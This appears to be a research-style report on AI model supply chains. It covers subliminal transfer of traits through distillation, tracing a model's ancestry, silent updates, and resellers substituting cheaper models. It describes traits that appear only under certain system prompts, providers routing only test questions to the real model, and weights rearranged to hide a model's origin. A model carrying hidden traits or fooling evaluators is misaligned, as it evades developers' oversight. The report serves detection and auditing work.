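The experiment did not combine instructions from several companies, so it cannot show what happens when they conflict. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. But the result means that a sentence can have more effect when the user cannot see it than when they can. If a reseller had told the summariser's model that its readers were insurers, the developer might notice only that the summaries had become less sympathetic to patients.

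Added instructions can also determine whether an inherited trait appears. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student model on number lists that gave it a preference for wolves. It named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, close to the original model's 8.9%. A developer could therefore test a model without detecting a trait, which could then appear after an intermediary changed a line of instructions.

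An intermediary's instructions, unlike a trait in the weights, disappear when the developer stops using that intermediary. A developer who runs an open-weight model on its own machines controls the whole system prompt.

### When inheritance is weak

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as fragile and trace it to LoRA, a common low-cost fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, though the best size depended on which animal preference was being passed on, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with small added sets.

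Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get a trait to pass when they fine-tuned every weight of Pythia-160M, a research model far smaller than those in the other two studies. So the effect can occur with full fine-tuning, but there is reasonably good evidence that full fine-tuning makes it weaker or rarer.

Tang and colleagues also tested what counts as "the same base." They trained students on a teacher's number lists and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

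| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every comparison | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| The same starting weights, but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The same design, but different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

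A trait can therefore pass without a shared base, but it usually passes weakly or not at all. The Llama student's few percent and the Nemotron student's failure to learn letter counting are consistent with this. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer from judges of another model family.

These comparisons mostly used number lists, which are convenient for experiments but are not what most developers train on. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two 2026 studies in which ordinary language carried an influence between model families. In one of them, it did so more readily than numbers. Training directly on a teacher's probabilities can also make transfer easier. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, partly because a teacher can give the word "bear" a raised probability even where it writes something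 else. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

Chance also affects what a model inherits. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. Yet the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left its student little to train on and the trait disappeared.

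Real training sets also mix text from many sources, which could dilute any one teacher's influence. Vo and colleagues consider it an open question whether traits in such a mixture would fade, interfere with one another or reinforce one another. Dubiński and colleagues point out that real distillation datasets are larger than theirs and may contain material related to the trait, either of which could make transfer stronger.

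The summariser's developer could lower the risk by buying fictional notes generated by a model with a different base, but it would still need to find out what that model's base was. Switching model families would also give less protection than the experiments with numbers suggest, because the notes are ordinary language.

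## Can a developer find out a model's ancestry by testing it?

The summariser's developer could avoid some inherited traits if it knew which base model its supplier had started from. If the supplier's documents don't name the base model, the developer can try to identify it by testing. If it can download the supplier's model, it can compare the weights with those of possible parents. If it can only send the model questions, it can compare the answers instead.

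Such tests would be useful for many models on Hugging Face. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models there state no parent. The site does not verify the parents stated for the rest.

### Comparing weights

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, so two teams that do this separately end up with weights that have almost nothing in common, even if they chose the same design. Fine-tuning starts with the parent model's weights and usually changes them only a little. A tester can therefore look for shared ancestry by measuring how closely two models' weights match, position by position.

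One common measure is cosine similarity. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a quantised copy of Mistral-7B with the original, the similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

The modelDNA tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix it samples, always at the same positions, so that any two models of the same shape can be compared directly. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes around two minutes and requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. The tool also measures how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, a pattern that tends to survive heavier training. It uses these measurements to calculate a probability and reports a parent only if that probability is 0.9 or above.

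Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent, with eight candidates for each. It picked the right parent every time. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and none of the 107 pairs of unrelated models they also tested scored above 0.66. Bin Adil and Aamir describe this as "no errors at this scale". Their caution is appropriate because, by a standard rule of thumb, a test with no false alarms in 107 tries could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 3%.

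Cisco has released a similar tool, the Model Provenance Kit, with a database of about 150 base models. To check whether two models are related, the kit first compares their configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If the files don't settle the question, it calculates five measures from the weights, such as the geometric relationships between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and combines them into a single score. Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four.

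Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives the kit's precision (the share of reported links that are real) as 98.1% and its recall (the share of real links that it reports) as 94.6%. Those figures imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width. The kit identified every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy in the set and correctly distinguished Llama-2 from Open LLaMA.

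Comparing weights can also recover the proportions in which models were merged, provided the tester has the right candidates. If two models were merged, their weights at one position are 0.5 and 0.7, and the merged weight is 0.6, the merge must have used them in equal parts. Each of half a million sampled positions gives an equation like this, and the tool looks for the proportions that best fit them all. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

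### A high score with nothing to compare it to

On 1 January 2026 the chief executive of Sionic AI accused Upstage, a fellow Korean company, of building its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was taking part in a programme that required entrants to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accusation was based on a 96.8% similarity between certain sections of the two models' "LayerNorm" parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale signals inside the network. Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record.

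Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains why such a score meant so little. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together in nearly any language model, so two unrelated models score highly as well. Suppose that in both models these weights average 1 and vary independently by about 0.1. The expected cosine similarity is then

1<sup>2</sup> / (1<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup>) = 0.99

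with no connection between the models at all. A tester has to know what unrelated models usually score before a high number means anything.

Such a comparison doesn't always settle the dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of certain weights changed from layer to layer. Unrelated pairs usually scored between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the link, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. Upstage could show its own training record, but a downstream developer who doubts a supplier's model has no such record to consult.

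### Comparing answers

Customers of a hosted product like Cursor's Composer 2 can see only what it writes. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation:

1. Collect a few thousand short prompts that could continue in many ways. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
2. Give the same prompts to the suspect model, to each candidate parent and to some control models, which are comparable models known not to be its ancestors. Record only the first token each one produces.
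3. For every candidate and control, calculate μ, the share of prompts on which its token matches the suspect's.
4. Take the model with the highest μ. If it is a control, report no parent. If it is a candidate, check whether its lead over every other model is too large to be chance.

Suppose the suspect agrees with one candidate on 34% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 28%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the six-point lead is five standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. With only 100 prompts, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and the same lead could easily be luck. As the number of comparisons grows, the test requires stronger evidence in each one to keep the overall risk of mistaking a lucky lead for a real one at 5%.

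Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face, with more than 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90 to 95% and recall 80 to 90%. The true parent had the highest μ in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. No version of the test could do much better than these rates, since it can only pick the most similar model.

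The 5% limit accounts for similarities that arise by chance, but two models can be unusually similar for other reasons. In the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to detect weaker similarities unrelated to descent.

The test's accuracy also depends on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision in the more varied collection fell below 10%. They give the example of two independently developed medical models that answer alike because medicine constrains what they can say. If the summariser's developer compared a medical model only with general-purpose controls, it could easily mistake that similarity for shared ancestry.

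Testers can also choose their prompts more cleverly. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's weights to search for prompts on which the model rates one word only slightly more probable than another. A descendant tends to keep these narrow rankings, and an unrelated model is unlikely to share dozens of them. On about 700 fine-tuned or quantised descendants of five base models, this method found most of the true links with almost no false alarms. The tester needs full access to the base model but can query the suspected descendant through an ordinary paid API. Results are better if the provider also returns the probabilities of possible words.

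Hosting makes testing harder in a way that the benchmarks mostly leave out. *Stemma* (2026) warns that evidence from particular responses can change with prompting, deployment or further adaptation. If a reseller has added its own instructions to a hosted model, the tester is comparing the candidate parent with the model plus those instructions.

### Grandparents and the order of descent

A test that returns only the closest model will leave out the grandparent, even when the grandparent is on the list of candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to return every ancestor among the candidates with a stated level of confidence. The method measures how far each candidate's answers are from the tested model's, then tests whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest by more than chance would allow.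 If it does, the method adds it to the answer set and repeats the test on the remaining candidates, stopping when none stands out.

Qiu and colleagues tested it on 455 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. When the 50 candidates included a parent and a grandparent, the answer set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it seldom included any other model. They used 100,000 prompts by default, though results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000, depending on the number of ancestors to find.

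The theorem behind the method guarantees that it will miss an ancestor no more than 5% of the time, given enough prompts. But the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates that tie for closest to the suspect. In Qiu and colleagues' measurements, models were more similar to their parents than to their grandparents, so the ancestors in a real family do not tie. The 96% result is therefore better evidence that the method can find grandparents than the theorem is. There is no evidence either way for great-grandparents, because the researchers found only 13 chains that long and left them out.

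In the same study, matching exact words separated parents from unrelated models most clearly, but comparing the meaning of responses worked better for grandparents. Repeated fine-tuning seems to change a model's wording faster than the meaning of its responses.

None of this gives the direction of descent. If model A agrees with model B on 34% of prompts, B agrees with A on 34% too. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, get round this with a measure that does depend on direction. Fine-tuning a model on some examples raises the probability it gives to those examples, and its descendants inherit part of the increase. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make A, then A on summarising to make B, then B on translation to make C, and finally C on dialogue to make D. A tester who wants to find C's parent can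 compare C with each of the others:

| Candidate | Change in mathematics | Change in summarising | Change in translation | Change in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Rise | Rise | Rise | None |
| A | None | Rise | Rise | None |
| B (the true parent) | None | None | Rise | None |
| D (C's child) | None | None | None | Fall |

Each entry is the change in probability from the candidate to C. Only the true parent shows a single rise and no other change. The method scores each candidate by its largest rise minus the larger of its second-largest rise and its largest fall. It then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

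Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees of seven or nine models each. The method identified the right parent for 74% of models when it used the actual training examples, and for 56% when it used other examples of the same kinds of task. The second result is only a little better than the 51% from a simpler method that compares answers and starts with the root model already identified. Guessing would be right about one time in six for most of the trees.

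Traces of earlier generations were the first to disappear when the test used similar examples instead of the actual training examples. With the actual examples, the measure correctly showed a rise for 22 of 24 tasks that a model's ancestors had been trained on. With similar examples, it did so for fewer than half, but it still detected the model's own most recent fine-tuning in 25 of 32 cases.

Longer trees did not clearly make individual links harder to find. With the training examples, the method found 80% of parents in the trees with an extra generation and 73% in otherwise identical shorter trees. Without the examples, it found 63% and 67%. But a developer tracing a long chain has to identify every link correctly. If each step had a 74% chance of success and the steps were independent, all three steps in a three-step chain would succeed about 41% of the time. At 56% per step, that falls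 to about 17%.

These trials were also easier than real life because the tester knew every model in the tree and every task used for fine-tuning, and no models had been merged. A method with access to the weights recovered every link in every tree, though not its direction, so open-weight models are far easier to trace than hosted ones.

### Image models

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, tried to trace image generators from their pictures alone, without choosing the prompts. They used the pictures to calculate a fingerprint for each of 18 models with a known family tree. For all 153 pairs of models, they compared the distance between the fingerprints with the number of steps between the models in the tree. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The fingerprints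 therefore carry some information about how distantly two models are related, but far too little to count the generations between them.

The method's accuracy depended more on how a model had been changed than on how many times. For lightly modified descendants, such as small fine-tunes and merges, it matched 551 of 576 sets of images to the right base model. For fine-tunes that gave a model a strong visual style, such as anime, it matched 1 of 360.

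A single part of a model can also produce much of its fingerprint. Many image generators end with a decoder, which turns the model's internal result into a picture. When the researchers replaced the decoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the one from version 2.1, the method attributed all 24 sets of images to version 2.1. A developer relying on such a test could therefore name the wrong parent if one part of the model came from elsewhere.

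### Traces of Qwen in NVIDIA's models

Most of these studies measure success on models whose parents the researchers already know. Chang and colleagues asked whether a known relationship can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed a model. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron models, grouped by the weights each started from.

The researchers used Cisco's method, which compares weights, with a catalogue of 184 models. They also used VAIL's method, which runs each model on fixed inputs and builds a fingerprint from the scores it gives to possible next tokens, with a catalogue of 1,159 models. For each Nemotron model, they found the nearest neighbours in the catalogue, 15 with Cisco's method and 100 with VAIL's, and calculated the share that were Qwen models. They divided this by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue to get the "enrichment", which is 1 if Qwen models are as common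 among the neighbours as in the catalogue.

| Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Enrichment, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour | Enrichment, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from Qwen weights | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| Started from NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Started from Llama weights | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |
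| All | 15.3% | 1.27 | 21.7% | 1.46 |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents, and chance would very rarely produce that order so clearly. The result from the weights is less conclusive for all Nemotron models together, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 1.56 and so just includes 1, which would mean no enrichment.

Models that started from NVIDIA's own weights behave more like Qwen models than the average model in the catalogue does, but their weights look no closer to Qwen's than average. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. If so, the behavioural method would be detecting an influence that leaves no mark of shared ancestry in the weights. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but say they cannot distinguish it from differences between the two catalogues and methods,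 or from chance.

The study presents its findings as evidence of agreement with NVIDIA's documents, not as an independent reconstruction of how the models were trained. Two models can resemble each other because they share a design, training data, a teacher or a training goal. The study also used NVIDIA's documents to sort the models into groups. Under Cisco's own rules, statistical similarity is never enough to establish a provenance link. The rules require official documents that name the parent, direct verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative third-party analysis.

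The averages would not help much with a single undocumented model either. The Qwen share of neighbours ranged from 7 to 33% both for individual models that started from Qwen's weights and for those that started from NVIDIA's own. A developer who measured 20% for a new Nemotron model could not tell which weights it started from.

### Searching a long list of candidates

A test that works well on one suspected parent can work badly as a search tool. Suppose a developer checks a model against 1,000 candidates, two of which are true ancestors. The test has 85% recall and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. The developer can expect

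2 × 85% = 1.7 true hits and 998 × 1% ≈ 10 false ones.

Only about one in seven of the models the test flags is a real ancestor, even though the test wrongly flags just 1% of unrelated models. The table shows how this share changes with the number of candidates and the false-alarm rate, assuming two true ancestors and 85% recall throughout.

| Candidates | False-alarm rate | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real |
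|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.7 | 10 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.7 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.7 | 100 | 2% |

Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026. None of the studies here has tested enough unrelated pairs to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01%. Cisco's kit apparently had one false alarm in 56 unrelated pairs, a rate of nearly 2%, though Cisco deliberately chose difficult pairs.

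A second, equally accurate test would remove almost all the false hits if its errors were independent of the first test's, leaving about 1.4 true hits and 0.1 false ones from the original 1,000 candidates. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because false hits are rarely random. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares the words that models consider most likely, found an average similarity of 0.48 between models trained separately on identical data, 0.39 between fine-tunes of a shared base, and 0.22 between models with no documented relationship. Two models trained on the same data can therefore look more closely related than two fine-tunes of the same base, and another test based on behaviour could well make the same mistake.

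The same study tested whether the exact base could be identified for five models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, a group that includes the parent of NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B. The true base always ranked first or second, but its average rank was 1.8, so the top candidate was wrong for four of the five models.

A developer can make the search easier by excluding candidates newer than the model being tested, and the model's design and vocabulary usually rule out many others. Judging all the candidates together also helps. Qiu and colleagues found that tests which judge each candidate separately linked more unrelated models to the one being tested as the list grew. Their own method stayed accurate with up to 100 candidates, the most they tried. Some false hits do little harm. A developer who only wants to know whether a model belongs to the Qwen family still gets the right answer from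 a hit on the wrong Qwen model.

### What the tests miss

Shortening the candidate list too far creates the opposite problem, because a test cannot find an ancestor that is not on the list and may identify a relative instead. For example, AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of the merged model Monarch-7B. When Bin Adil and Aamir included Monarch-7B among the candidates, their tool attributed AlphaMonarch entirely to it. When they left it out and kept the grandparents, the tool gave one of them a weight of 0.44. The tool correctly did not label the result a merge, but someone who read only the weights could mistake them for a merge recipe. An outsider's list can never include an unpublished model, and many companies fine-tune from internal versions they do not release.

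| Upstream component | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| A listed parent, lightly fine-tuned | Usually found | Usually found |
| A listed parent, heavily altered | Sometimes missed | Often missed |
| A parent not on the list | Missed, or a relative found instead | Missed, or a relative found instead |
| The teacher of a distilled model | Missed unless it shares weights with the student | May leave a resemblance with several possible causes |
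| A model that wrote some of the training data | Missed unless it shares weights with the suspect | May leave a resemblance with several possible causes |
| A dataset | Missed | Missed, unless the tester has specific text to look for |

Distillation is so common that failing to detect it is a serious gap. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect it, because the student model takes no weights from its teacher. For AceReason-Nemotron-7B, such a method could find the Qwen ancestors but not the teacher, R1.

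Changes to a model's structure can also make a comparison fail. One company had built a 48-layer model by extending a 32-layer one, and modelDNA reported no match because it could not line up the layers. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could also rearrange its weights without changing its behaviour. Bin Adil and Aamir include one measure that is meant to work despite such rearrangement, but they do not claim that it would stop a determined opponent. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade their test.

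The summariser's developer can find out least about datasets. None of these methods would reveal that the hospital's specimen notes came from the same web corpus as the base model's training text. The developer could check whether the base model completes those notes word for word, as Wu and colleagues did with mathematics problems, but it would first have to suspect the overlap.

To find out whether the model that wrote the fictional notes shares the summariser's base, the developer would have to test that model, but the developer bought only the notes. It can't run the test unless the seller names the model or lets the developer send it a few thousand prompts.

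## Which kinds of monitoring are lost when upstream components are unknown?

A developer that doesn't know its upstream components loses the kinds of monitoring aimed at a particular component or fault. It cannot monitor a component it has never heard of, and, as Hopkins and colleagues warn, it may not know that it should watch for a hidden interaction. The note summariser's developer can still measure how good its summaries are.

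| Kind of monitoring | What the developer has to know | What it loses otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for new versions | The name and version of each ancestor | News that someone upstream has changed or corrected a component |
| Receiving notices of flaws and incidents | Which notices apply to its product | Warning before the fault appears in its own product |
| Testing for an ancestor's known weakness | Which ancestor has the weakness | A short, targeted test |
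| Inspecting intermediate outputs | Which models run inside the product, and what each one produces | Sight of the stage where an error began |
| Tracing a fall in quality to its cause | What changed upstream, and when | A short list of suspects |

### Watching for new versions

Even if the summariser runs on downloaded weights, its developer needs to know about later releases, because the base model's maker may have found and corrected a fault. The developer can follow announcements about any parent model it can name, but it will probably hear about a correction to a grandparent only if the parent's maker passes the news on.

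A hosted model can change while the product is in use, even if its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider doesn't disclose. The provider may have altered the weights, or only a safety filter, a system prompt or the rules for routing requests to servers.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on what they disclose about such changes. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document how customers can "pin" a version so that they keep calling the same one. Many undated names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight of the nine keep a public changelog, but fewer than half record changes in how an existing model behaves. None gives outsiders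 a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in its safety report. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, comes closest. It identifies each version by a code calculated from the version's contents, so developers can check that they are still using the version they tested.

Even a pinned model may not behave the same way a year later. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. GPT-4.1 received the same 5,400 requests under the same dated model name in September 2025 and September 2026. On average, it gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and €13,000 more in 2026. Across nine such effects, chance alone would produce an overall change this large about one time in 200, although no single effect's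 change passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later closely matched the 2026 results.

Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model itself or only how it ran the model. The other three models from the 2025 round could not be retested in the same way, because their providers had retired two of them and a host had withdrawn the third from the service used for the test.

### How often hosted models change

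Concern about unannounced change goes back to a 2023 study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study compared two openly different versions, so it is weak evidence of silent updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), however, describes the drop as happening "without any version change".

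Their own monitoring provides better evidence. They tracked 189 endpoints, each one model at one host, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to several possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they flagged only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a developer whose product relied on three such endpoints could expect two or three suspected changes a year.

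Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Even when a model's weights are public, a host can run it differently, for instance by quantising it to save money. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, but the tracking ended in 2025, so this does not conflict with Facchini's result. The researchers asked hosts about suspected changes, and two replied that they could not share details.

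*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting model changes that works when the provider returns only text. The researchers looked for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even a slight change to the model tends to make it always begin with the same one. Eight of 53 endpoints changed in this way within 23 days, which would be about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The researchers had chosen cheap endpoints, so the rate may be lower elsewhere.

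One of the eight changes matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had begun redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A developer whose supplier used Together AI would have had no reason to read that changelog unless it knew which host its supplier used.

### When the seller supplies a different model

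*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider secretly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

The strongest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official versions are unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8%, while all three resellers' versions scored about 37%.

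A failed fingerprint check does not prove model substitution, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the other 14 services. They also warn that an endpoint that passes the check may later use a different model.

Substitution is harder to catch when it is partial, such as when a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. It measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, allows for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the responses that are still too surprising. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two earlier tests, which the researchers adapted to the same conditions, never detected it. But in one set-up, where the cheaper model was the previous release of the advertised one, the new test also never detected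 the substitution, even with 400 requests.

The test requires the weights of the advertised model, so a customer can use it to check a host that sells Qwen or Gemma but not one that sells GPT-5. A developer whose supplier has never named its model has nothing to compare the responses with.

### Why notices stop after one hop

A supplier can notify its customers, but it usually has no list of its customers' customers. Hopkins and colleagues observe that many organisations in AI supply chains deal with "often anonymous stakeholders". Moonshot may know that Fireworks AI hosts Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor uses it, but it has no reason to know which companies' programmers use Cursor. If a developer downloads an open-weight model without signing a contract, as DoorDash and Airbnb did, a notice may not reach even that developer.

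A direct customer could forward the notice but may have reasons not to. If Cursor had forwarded a warning about Kimi when it launched Composer 2, it would have revealed the base model that its announcement left out. A customer may also think it has dealt with the problem. For example, a reseller whose host retires a model might switch to another and see no need to tell anyone.

Forwarding a notice also takes time. Facchini examined the documents of five model providers and one host, and found that the notice they promised before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. Together AI promised two to three weeks. If a reseller took two weeks to forward that notice, the summariser's developer would have a week at most to test a replacement. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for the models in the study but gave three. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or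 that the provider would announce changes.

Public notices can reach people the supplier doesn't know. When the quality of some Claude models fell in 2025, Anthropic posted updates on its status page under the heading *Model output quality* (2025). A clinic would have had a reason to check the page only if it knew its tool used Claude.

A similar problem arises in the other direction, when people report flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight involve some coordination with other organisations, but recipients do not share reports by default, so anyone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to tell each company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could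 take a day or more.

One group has developed a single reporting form that can go to every affected developer, security body and incident database. It builds on the group's earlier argument that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security holes. When the group released the form in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

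Even a finished version would depend on the reporter knowing something about the supply chain, because the form suggests recipients based on what the report describes. A doctor who finds a fault in the summariser could name the summariser, but probably not its base model. The base model's maker and the makers of other products built on it might then never hear of the fault.

Security researchers usually warn affected companies privately and give them time to act before publishing a flaw. That is difficult when nobody can list the companies. In May 2026 the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) was still urging organisations that receive AI flaw reports to decide how long to keep a flaw private when it affects "every API consumer".

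### Testing for an ancestor's known weakness

Suppose developers do receive a notice that a certain base model switches to French when a note mentions a particular rare drug. Suppose also that models distilled from it do so 23.5% of the time, like the students in the number-list experiment. A developer who knows that its summariser descends from that model can test 12 notes that mention the drug and have a better than 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the drug appears in one note in 10,000, a developer who tests random notes needs about 127,000 of them for the same chance.

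A developer who doesn't know the summariser's ancestry could instead test it for every published weakness of any model. This is sensible when the tests are cheap and a program can mark the answers, and it may catch problems that have nothing to do with ancestry. Zhu and colleagues note that an attack on one AI system will often work on another. But testing for everything becomes expensive when a clinician has to judge each answer. Knowing the ancestry helps a developer decide which tests to run first.

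A model's ancestry only suggests which weaknesses to test for. Fine-tuning may have removed a weakness, or the summariser's own instructions may prevent it from appearing, so the developer still has to test for it.

### Inspecting intermediate outputs

When several models run one after another, a developer can check what each passes to the next. Suppose the hiring tool's document reader, text extractor and candidate-quality model are each right 97% of the time, and any error makes the final rating wrong. The tool is then right 91.3% of the time (0.97<sup>3</sup>). If an update lowers the text extractor's accuracy to 94%, the tool's accuracy falls to 88.4%.

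To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, a developer who sees only the ratings would need to check about 1,790 cases before the update and as many after it. If the developer could check the extracted text directly, about 750 would be enough, and it would know which supplier to contact. A company that buys all the stages as a single service loses both advantages.

A provider can also hide the intermediate steps of a single model, such as the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Chauvin and colleagues could not monitor two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon's Bedrock service, because their method needs the first word a model writes and Bedrock did not show the reasoning. A developer who knew which of these models its supplier used could download a copy and read its reasoning, although the copy might not behave exactly like Amazon's.

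The summariser runs as a single model, so the nearest equivalent is to give the same note to its base model. If both leave out a drug dose, the developer has reason to suspect that the fault began upstream. The developer can make this comparison only if it has access to the base model.

### Tracing a fall in quality to its cause

Once a developer knows that quality has fallen, it has to find out why, which can be hard even for a company that runs the model itself. For example, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change then made it worse, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Two other bugs overlapped with it, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

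Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*). Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read.

The effect depended on where customers bought the model. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, about one-ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service. A developer who used Bedrock and saw a large fall in quality could reasonably have looked for another cause. A developer who bought the model through a reseller, without knowing which service the reseller used, could not have narrowed the search this way.

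Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding tool Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the model that developers reach directly through Anthropic's API. A developer whose supplier used the API could therefore rule out all three changes, but only if it knew how the supplier accessed the model.

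The dates of upstream changes also help a developer diagnose problems. If the summariser got worse on the day its host changed models, the developer can start by investigating that change. But Facchini found that providers usually give dates for retiring or redirecting a model and don't date changes to how they run the same model. OpenAI, for example, says only that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can affect the output.

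### What testing the finished product costs

A developer who knows nothing about its ancestors can still keep a fixed set of test cases and run it on every version of its product. The main cost is the number of cases. Suppose the summariser's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,770

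cases for each version. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. If a clinician takes five minutes to check each summary, that is about 150 hours of work per version.

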